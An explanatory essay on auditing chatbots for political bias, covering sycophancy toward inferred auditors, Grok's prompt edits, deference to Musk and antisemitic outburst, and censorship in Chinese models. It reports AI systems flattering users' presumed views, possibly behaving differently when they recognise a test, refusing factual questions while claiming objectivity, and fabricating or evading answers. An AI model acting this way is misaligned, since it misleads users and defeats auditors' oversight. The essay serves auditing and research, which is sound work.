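Auditors usually assume that a chatbot gives everyone the same answers it gives them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested this assumption on six models, using 30,990 responses to political questionnaires. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. On the 500 survey questions that most divided Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered this to between 14% and 43%. Presenting the user as a progressive Democrat instead raised it to between 85% and 93%.

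Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. Even when the prompt didn't identify that person, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers conclude that standard audits partly measure how a model adapts to who it assumes the auditor is.

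By one measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. That ratio can mislead, because models that already agreed with Democrats on about three quarters of the questions had little room to move further left. Bućan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own experiment with personas. They argue that earlier audits disagreed about which way models are easier to push partly because some measured how far a model moved and others measured how close it came to the target. A model that starts on the left must move further to reach a target on the right, even if it follows both instructions equally well.

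The added sentence is also ambiguous, because a model might read it as an instruction to answer as a Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that ideologically committed models should resist such an instruction, yet the models that leaned furthest left moved the most. This isn't convincing, because models that play a Republican will end up in much the same place wherever they start, so those that start furthest left will move the most. Their question about what the user wants to hear is better evidence, although a model's explanation of its answers may not match what produces them. When they described the user as an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the answers hardly changed. An audit with no stated identity may therefore be a fair guide to how a chatbot treats people who reveal nothing about their politics.

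Törnberg and Schimmel used questionnaires, but sycophancy could also distort a paired-prompt audit. Someone who asks for an essay against gun control is probably conservative. A chatbot that enthusiastically helps everyone with whatever they seem to believe would pass the audit, even though it told conservatives and liberals opposite things. Testers can separate the two effects by requesting both essays as a conservative and then as a liberal.

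*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment, with 7,500 conversations on six systems. Each scripted user revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted refusals as results instead of discarding them. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma refused them all. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

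The older Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to liberal users as well. Timoneda reports that Grok's average position stayed flat between the two versions even though its treatment of liberal users changed. An audit that reported only the average would have missed that change. To detect an owner steering only the users most open to persuasion, an auditor would have to record results for each group of users.

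### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise a test even if its developer hasn't trained it on Anthropic's published pairs, because a neat political request with no surrounding conversation doesn't look much like ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the test conditions, and an owner could similarly instruct a chatbot to answer neutrally only when it recognises a test.

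Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by keeping some requests secret, publishing them after the audit and writing new ones for the next. If a chatbot did much better on the published pairs than on secret ones of similar difficulty, that would be evidence that the developer had trained it for the test. Auditors can use ordinary accounts on the company's own website or app and place the political question in the middle of a longer conversation, as Timoneda did. Testing the public product also matters because a model's neutrality without a system prompt does little to prevent slant under a partisan one. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, models refused only about 1% of questions even when the instructions allowed them to.

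### Subjects outside left and right

Anthropic and Phan and colleagues built their pairs around American politics. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) tested a wider range of opinion in *POW*. They had 27 models write more than 17,000 essays in the roles of people with extreme views, then measured how much of a political map each model would cover. The map runs from left to right on one axis and from authoritarian to libertarian on the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67.5% of it and DeepSeek-R1 covered 1.3%. Most models would not or could not argue for strongly authoritarian positions on either the left or the right, so an audit that compared only left with right could give such a model a perfect score.

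Declining to argue for dictatorship may be a sensible policy, but the same audit would also miss a chatbot that protected its owner's business interests. Testers can look for this by identifying who could steer the chatbot and what they would want, then swapping the relevant names, such as those of two companies or two governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has made this kind of comparison between countries.

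For a subject with no natural opposite, such as a lawsuit against the owner, comparing answers over time works better than comparing sides. An auditor can ask about the lawsuit every week and see when the answers change, but this works only if the auditor thinks to ask about it before the owner changes the answers.

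## Grok's changing instructions, 2025 and 2026

Most of the people who caught changes in Grok's answers in 2025 were users of X, the social network that Elon Musk owned along with xAI, and they had no test questions or archive of old answers. Anyone on X can tag Grok in a public post and get a public reply, so thousands of people can see the same odd answer and compare it with others. Grok also has its own website and app, where conversations are as private as they are with ChatGPT. If xAI had made the same changes only there, outsiders would probably have noticed some of them much later or not at all.

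### An edit to protect Musk and one about South Africa

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, X users found a new line in its system prompt that instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI left its prompts open for users to inspect (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk wasn't involved. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. When Fortune asked Grok about misinformation, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

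Babuschkin said the episode showed the system working as it should. Users had read the instruction, and the company had soon removed it. But the instruction restricted which sources Grok could use, so a person who asked who spreads misinformation would have received a normal-looking list with two names missing. Users caught the edit because they could read the prompt and because it named both men in plain English.

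The next edit to the prompt was noticeable from Grok's answers alone. For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok answered questions on many subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white South Africans are victims of a campaign of racial killing. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Many of the replies were later deleted.

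xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 in the morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the edit had bypassed its review process and violated its policies, but it didn't name the person responsible. Many people suspected Musk because he grew up in South Africa and often shares claims about violence against white people there, and because the Trump administration had just admitted dozens of white South Africans as refugees. No evidence has emerged that he ordered the edit.

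xAI made three promises in response. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and where readers can see each dated change. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### "Politically incorrect" instructions and antisemitic posts

In June 2025 a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in America since 2016. According to Xataka On's *'Major Fail'*, Grok replied that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, and cited the Capitol riot and a mass shooting in El Paso. Musk objected that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and said he would fix it.

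Early in July, xAI changed Grok's published prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, attributed the shift to the new wording, which he considered more aggressive than earlier versions.

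The instruction about the media is less sensible than it sounds, because a model that discounts journalists' views has to get its views elsewhere, and Grok's most readily available alternative was posts on X. Earlier in the year, the Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* had found that Grok's election answers relied heavily on news outlets.

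On July 8 Grok began praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In one exchange recorded by PBS, a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", and Grok recommended Hitler. xAI switched off Grok's replies that day and apologised on July 11. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update to code behind Grok's X account had brought back old instructions the company no longer meant to use. xAI said the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours.

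xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and testing the results. It blamed the instruction that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", along with instructions to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. Grok therefore responded to hateful threads with more hatred. The worst replies came on X, where Grok reads other people's posts before answering, which fits this explanation. However, outsiders couldn't repeat xAI's tests without its code.

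xAI's account of this episode is fairly credible. Many people had blamed the published permission to be "politically incorrect", which xAI withdrew after the scandal, but xAI restored similar wording within about a week and press accounts record no second outbreak of Nazi posts. If that permission had been enough to cause the outbreak, it should have happened again. xAI's account also shows that the promised review had failed to stop a harmful change. The monitoring team didn't prevent a long delay either, since xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but by its own timetable the update remained live until about three in the afternoon.

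### Grok's deference to Musk

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and users soon noticed that it was looking up its owner's opinions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Before replying, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion, immigration and free speech, but none when a user asked about the best type of mango.

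In a test by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily, Grok consulted Musk's posts for some questions but not for most. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it said that the Democrat Zohran Mamdani's plan for a higher minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". But when users asked whom "one" should support, it drew on a range of sources and set out arguments for each side.

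xAI's published prompt didn't tell Grok to consult Musk. For controversial subjects, it asked for sources representing all parties. Willison suggested that the model had inferred from knowing who built and owned it that Musk's opinions were a guide to its own. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on July 15, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so as to align itself with the company.

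If that is right, nobody deliberately caused the searches, so they weren't steering. But they had much the same effect as an order to agree with the owner. Users discovered them because Grok displays its searches and some of its reasoning. Otherwise they would have seen only a one-word answer, and it would have taken hundreds of questions to show that Grok's answers matched Musk's opinions unusually often.

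xAI responded within days. On July 13 it added a note to the prompt saying that this was "not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model. Two days later it told Grok that its answers must come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

In November 2025, Grok told X users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and ranked among the greatest minds in history. Many of the replies later disappeared. Musk said that users had manipulated Grok with "adversarial prompting" into being absurdly positive about him. Some users had asked leading questions to see how far the praise would go, but that doesn't explain why it went so far. Testers could have asked the same questions about another billionaire to check whether Grok favored Musk. Nobody outside xAI has established whether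 the praise came from an instruction, the model's training or the posts it read on X.

### The New York Times test

Screenshots from X show that Grok could give slanted answers. To measure how far its answers had moved overall, the New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under different system prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that the reporters used Grok's API, which lets programmers run the model in their own software. Before the questions, they inserted prompts that xAI had used between May and July 2025, to recreate how Grok had behaved on those dates. The newspaper analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

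| Date of Grok's instructions | What xAI had changed | Results |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Starting point for the comparison | Grok declined to say which side was more violent "without neutral statistics" |
| July 6 | Allowed "politically incorrect" claims | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| July 8 | Withdrew the permission after the antisemitic posts | Answers swung to the left; Grok called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
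| July 11 | Told Grok to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media "blindly" | More than half the answers were further right than in May; Grok said there were only two genders |

The shift was largest on government and the economy. On social questions such as abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that these answers had moved further left, widening the gap between subjects. A general instruction to distrust the media evidently doesn't move every opinion in the same direction.

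The Times also put the same questions to a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the consumer instructions. That version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The comparison separates the effect of the prompt from that of training, because a rightward lean produced by training should have appeared in the business version too. Brookings, which also found in its own quizzes that Grok had moved right, considered fine-tuning, a form of post-training, the most likely cause. The Times test is better evidence of the cause, at least for mid-2025, because the reporters changed the prompt directly and the answers changed with it.

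The test's forty-one survey questions cover only part of politics, and they differ from the arguments that people ask Grok to settle on X. The reporters could recreate only instructions that they had, so they couldn't test the old ones that xAI accidentally revived on July 7. Resembling ChatGPT and Gemini is also a questionable definition of neutral, because Americans rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning in the survey that Harrison describes.

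### Errors, a correction or the owner's views

xAI has blamed a different cause in almost every episode: an employee's misguided initiative, an unauthorised edit, a coding error, the model's own reasoning and manipulation by users. Each explanation is plausible by itself. Chatbots can produce Nazi material when nobody wants them to. The Intercept (2025) recalls that Microsoft's chatbot Tay did so within hours of its release in 2016, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by users. Musk gained nothing from "MechaHitler", and the baseball replies made a claim he takes seriously look ridiculous.

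Critics are suspicious because so many of the mistakes favoured Musk. People at xAI wrote an instruction about misinformation that protected him and Trump from criticism, and another about South Africa that promoted a claim he shares. Grok also made mistakes that went against him. In February 2025 it told users that he and Trump deserved the death penalty, which xAI also fixed, but that answer came from the model rather than from an instruction. The known instructions that moved Grok away from Musk's views, such as the July 15 rule against copying his opinions, were fixes made after public criticism.

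Musk's views could have affected Grok's answers even if he gave no order. An employee who believes that shielding the owner from criticism "would help" might do so without being asked, and the owner could truthfully deny any involvement. A rule against secret orders from the top wouldn't prevent this.

The published July edits differ because xAI wrote them openly and they followed Musk's complaints. His supporters can argue, with some evidence, that he was correcting a left-wing bias. In the survey Harrison describes, published before these edits, Americans rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. The Blaze's *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026) reported an informal experiment in which a systems engineer gave many chatbots a political quiz at least five times each. Nearly all landed on the left, while three versions of Grok landed at or slightly right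 of the centre. The Blaze is a conservative outlet and a quiz is a crude measure, but more careful studies have also found that most chatbots lean left. If Grok did too, moving it to the right could have made it more balanced.

Two of the changed answers are hard to reconcile with that defence, however. On political violence, Grok's answer changed from a claim supported by several studies to nearly the opposite because of an instruction, not new evidence. On the biggest threat to Western civilisation, its answer had been misinformation and disinformation. Brookings recounts that Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning, and that the next day a new version's answer was low birth rates. Misinformation is a debatable choice, but a correction for bias would have produced an answer that set out several candidates, not one that gave one of Musk's best-known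 worries.

The July edits were therefore steering, although Musk may have believed he was removing a bias. They didn't give him full control of the answers. After the July 11 edit, Grok still leaned left on social questions, and one of the two Brookings quizzes classified it as an "establishment liberal". xAI could change a particular answer overnight with prompt edits alone, but it struggled to give Grok a consistent political outlook that way.

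### What publishing the prompts achieved

In February Babuschkin had defended xAI's openness by saying that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". He later deleted the remark, but Willison quotes it in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Reading the instructions on GitHub was much easier than coaxing them out of Grok. Publication also allowed outsiders to date the "politically incorrect" wording almost to the day (The Decoder gives July 6, Quiroz-Gutierrez July 7), link it to the new answers within hours, and read the exact wording of each repair. Most importantly, a dated record of old instructions gives testers a way to recreate how Grok behaved before a change, even if nobody saved its answers at the time.

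xAI was unusually open in this respect. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly publishing prompts for several Grok products. Of the seven other developers it checked, only Anthropic published any for its leading systems. If OpenAI had made the same edits as xAI in July, outsiders would have had to infer them from ChatGPT's answers.

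xAI's published record of Grok's instructions was incomplete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a line about offending politically correct people, but when Willison searched the history on GitHub, the line wasn't there. xAI updated the page by hand, so an instruction could go into use without appearing in public. Willison suggested that the company publish every new prompt automatically. Even that might not have helped if the instructions came from code outside the published files.

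An auditor could check whether the published prompt is missing anything by running the model with it and comparing the answers with those of the public product. Kröger and Barkett's test for changes between two batches of answers would work well here. If the batches differed, the cause might be a hidden instruction, a filter, a search tool or a slightly different version of the model. The result would at least give journalists a precise question to ask the company.

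Publishing prompts also makes false accusations easier to answer. In July 2025 Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, was instructed to hide its prompt. He later added that a display fault might explain what the user saw, or Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. A complete, current copy of the prompt would have settled the matter quickly.

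### What the promises changed

Critics hardly needed a promise of neutrality to fault Grok's behaviour in February and May. In February it ignored unfavourable sources about its owner, which obviously contradicted its claim to seek the truth. In May it answered questions about baseball with replies about South Africa, which would embarrass any company. xAI's promise of truth did help outsiders when Grok 4 searched for Musk's views, because the company cited that promise as the reason to stop the searches. Truth can be an awkward standard for political opinions, but copying Musk's posts clearly doesn't meet it.

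The neutrality claim was more useful to critics in July. xAI mainly promises truth, but The Decoder reports that the company also describes Grok as committed to "political neutrality". Journalists could therefore present the rightward shift as a broken promise instead of a matter of taste. They still needed the old prompts to prove the shift and Musk's own posts to connect it with him.

Neutral language could also make xAI's instructions look more balanced than they were. According to The Decoder, the prompts xAI published after the July apology included an instruction to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" if a user tried to force a partisan answer. They also kept the assumption that media viewpoints are biased. Two months earlier, Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* had quoted the climate scientist Andrew Dessler's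 complaint that a new version of Grok was promoting fringe arguments that "don't deserve any rehearing". Asked why, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. A chatbot's explanation of its own design is poor evidence, but a careless attempt at neutrality would produce this kind of false balance.

xAI's conduct depended more on embarrassment than on either promise. It reversed the narrow, ridiculous changes within hours or days: the protection of Musk and Trump, the South African replies, the Nazi posts and the searches for Musk's opinions. The broader rightward instructions survived the criticism. xAI withdrew the permission to be "politically incorrect" when Grok was praising Hitler and restored it a week later. A slight slant that pleases the owner and much of the audience on X produces no comparable scandal, so xAI had little reason to remove it.

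### Grok since November 2025

xAI's commitment to publish its prompts seems to have lapsed after about six months. On September 23, 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, showed that it had last updated the Grok prompts on November 18, 2025. That was one day after the release of Grok 4.1 and about two days before the posts praising Musk. The company had updated several of its other projects on the same site in August and September 2026. In the meantime it had released Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6. It may still use some of the old instructions, but outsiders can't tell which.

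SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. The change of ownership did not reduce Musk's influence. By October researchers were testing Grok 4.7. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reports that its successor, Grok 4.8, was still in beta on November 29, with no release date.

Grok's political lean may also have moved from its instructions into the model itself, where publishing prompts wouldn't reveal it. In the 2025 New York Times test, Grok without its consumer instructions resembled ChatGPT and Gemini. In 2026, Phan and colleagues found Grok 4.3 well to the right of GPT-5.5. Researchers usually run such tests through the API, where Grok's consumer instructions don't apply. If Phan and colleagues did so, the newer model probably leans right even without those instructions. The two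 tests used different questions and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training is one possible cause of changes in Grok's answers. In June 2025 Musk said he wanted to use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain the model on the result. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* points out that fine-tuning takes weeks or months, so it poorly suits an impulsive executive. It adds that a company with a long-term plan to manipulate opinion could use fine-tuning to do so more subtly. A duty to publish prompts would not reveal this manipulation.

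Unpublished instructions are another possible cause. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI adds its own text to the start of requests sent through the API, and in 2025 that text was on GitHub. In October 2026, researchers who tested Grok's recommendations for the American midterm elections found additional, invisible instructions in some requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). Such instructions need not be political, since companies also use them to supply the date or describe search tools. If SpaceXAI published all its current instructions and let testers run the model without them, outsiders could measure how much of the lean comes from the instructions rather than training.

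## Chinese models and the duty to uphold official positions

The Chinese government publishes what it wants from chatbots in rules that bind every company offering one to the public in mainland China, whereas outsiders had to infer from Musk's posts what he wanted Grok to answer. The companies behind the leading Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, have not promised to be neutral between the government and its critics, and the law would make such a promise hard to keep. Researchers have also measured the steering in these models' answers.

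### The rules and their enforcement

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's list of approved civic virtues. It also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability. A company can break these rules with a true answer, since an accurate account of mass detentions in Xinjiang could well harm the nation's image.

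Under Article 17, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, explain that the state enforces these rules much as it does on social media. Companies do the censoring, and the CAC checks their work and can fine them or shut them down. According to a Carnegie Endowment report that Pan and Xu quote, specialised CAC teams have audited AI models, with a strong focus on answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC also ran a campaign against "the abuse of AI technology". The CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources of training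 data, and that companies such as 360 improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic content.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, describes how technical standards turn the broad wording of Article 4 into a test. A company must submit 2,000 questions. Its model has to handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A chatbot that avoided politics altogether could in principle fail, but companies probably write the harmless questions themselves and can keep them well away from anything sensitive. Each company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The first version of the standard dates from February 2024, and its successor took effect in November 2025. By then 611 AI services and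 306 apps had registered.

### 145 questions for nine models

To see how Chinese models handle politics, Pan and Xu wrote 145 requests for information about people, events, laws and organisations. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 2 from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2025). Each model received the full set in 100 separate conversations, or fewer for Ernie Bot, in a new random order each time.

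When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of requests, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. In the paper's supplement, Pan and Xu report that BaiChuan refused most often on democracy movements, such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It rarely refused to discuss China's leaders and their policies, and the other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

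The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The evidence of inaccuracy is weaker than the evidence of refusals. The researchers called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers to about 22% of requests, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so for only about 8%, within the American range.

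The inaccurate answers took three forms:

- **Disputing the premise:** when the researchers asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one.
- **Avoidance:** an answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law".
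- **Fabrication:** a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The false answer about Liu may have been an ordinary error. Censors have removed so much about him from the Chinese web that a model trained on it may have had too little information to answer correctly. The answer about Wei is harder to excuse, because it treats official confirmation as the test of truth. A developer could use that test to cast doubt on almost any fact the government dislikes.

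### Other explanations for the gap

Gaps in the Chinese web could also explain the refusals, even if no company had restricted its model. Pan and Xu tested this by repeating the requests in English with every model except Ernie Bot. If missing Chinese text were the whole cause, the gap between Chinese and American models should have largely disappeared in English. All the models tested refused less in English, but the language mattered much less than whether the developer was Chinese.

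Chinese models might also refuse more often because their makers have fewer resources, or customers who want more cautious chatbots. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive subjects in their set, including Xi Jinping, the law against domestic violence and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused requests about these subjects much less often, and the gap with the American models narrowed. A model that was weaker, or more cautious about everything, would have refused both kinds of request at similar rates. However, the researchers used their own judgment to choose the 30 subjects, and then checked that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. Some of the choices are debatable, such as counting the Great Chinese Famine as less sensitive but not the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it.

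ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models, and it was the only one whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but one model is very little evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship, and they conclude only that it may be an important factor. Given the wording of Article 4 and the CAC's audits, compliance with the law is the most likely reason for much of the gap, but the study doesn't show how much.

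### Refusals in the language of objectivity

When the researchers asked ChatGLM for basic facts about people and events, it sometimes apologised and refused on the grounds that, as an AI assistant, it could "only provide objective information", even though that was what they had requested. The wording sounds like a neutrality commitment, and a developer that defined neutrality as declining to take sides could claim that the refusal complied with it.

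A user who sees only that reply may conclude that the subject is too disputed to answer responsibly. Pan and Xu worry that this kind of censorship is harder to recognise than a blocked website, because the user still gets a polite response. People who already know about Tiananmen may ask about it to test the chatbot and lose little when it refuses, but somebody who has never heard of the massacre learns nothing and may not realise that anything is missing.

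Asking about a different country can expose the double standard. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Yadav, Ortu and colleagues took requests likely to trigger censorship in China and rewrote them for other countries. In their example, Qwen 2.5 refused a request that was sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France. According to CEIAS, the China Media Project, an American non-profit, got Qwen3 to produce the guidelines behind its answers. For questions about China, these included keeping the answer "positive and constructive" and avoiding negative statements, while those for the United States, Kenya and Belgium were "neutral and objective". A model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable, but the difference matches Qwen 2.5's answers.

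Developers can also present censorship as safety. To tell the two apart, Yadav and colleagues reduced each sensitive request to its subject and asked only whether the model could answer questions about it. A refusal to answer this can't be a response to a harmful request, since the user hasn't made one. By this measure, most of the seven models they tested, including Western ones, censored to some extent. However, the method misses slanted answers if they are complete and fluent.

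### Newer models that repeat the official line

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal only if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so their count also leaves out long replies that give the government's position. Later tests suggest that many Chinese models now reply this way.

The change is easiest to follow in DeepSeek. The China Media Project analysed data from SpeechMap, another non-profit, which had put 50 sensitive questions about China to successive versions. SpeechMap used an AI model to sort the answers. In Chinese, the December 2024 version answered 52% of the questions fully. The January 2025 version, R1, answered 30%, and that May's update answered 2%. Most of the other replies were evasive, and many used official slogans such as "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". In English, the May version was slightly more open than R1, so DeepSeek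 can't have lost the ability to answer.

Between the January and May releases, DeepSeek's chief executive attended a symposium chaired by Xi Jinping, and at least 72 local governments adapted the company's models for their services. The China Media Project infers that DeepSeek's success led to closer political control. The timing supports this, though no order to DeepSeek has become public.

The United States government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were modest, at 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack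 Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The government also had an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and a warning against relying on foreign systems.

CAISI's findings on another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, are more believable because some of them didn't serve that interest. In November 2025 it measured the share of party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. The agency described the model as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. It had expanded its set of questions, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

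CEIAS tested whether the pattern extends to answers about other countries. In April 2026 its researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on topics from food to human rights. Anthropic's Claude scored how far each answer drifted towards China. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon praised China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party". The table shows how often China-related material displaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics, excluding questions about Taiwan itself.

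| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The topic mattered more than the country's relations with China. Questions about cooking or geography caused no trouble unless they were about Taiwan. Qwen described Taiwanese food only after insisting that the island was an inalienable part of China. A model trained to recognise dangerous subjects, such as protests or political opposition, apparently reacts to them even when the question has nothing to do with China. The researcher took the idea from a warning about DeepSeek by Estonia's foreign intelligence service. The study asked each question only once in each language and relied on an AI grader, but the results in the table are large enough that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain them.

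The newest broad comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) by Ozerov of the evaluation company Vals AI, gives a more varied picture. It covers hundreds of questions put to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, while most other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. Some also criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Vals AI sells evaluations, so it benefits if customers believe models need testing, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one country's models.

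Ozerov's measure counts an answer as leaning towards China if it portrays the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so even an accurate favourable statement can raise a model's score. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and more of the models reasoned about what answer the test expected.

Commercial rivals report the harshest results. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and judged only 17% to 41% of the answers balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha benefits if European customers distrust Chinese models. Even Pan and Xu declared shares in American technology companies, though they reported that the holdings hadn't influenced their work. The testers used different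 questions and definitions of censorship, so their percentages aren't a sound basis for ranking models. But testers with different interests all found that Chinese models favour the government, and most of those who compared languages found that the models do so more in Chinese.

### Service filters and trained-in censorship

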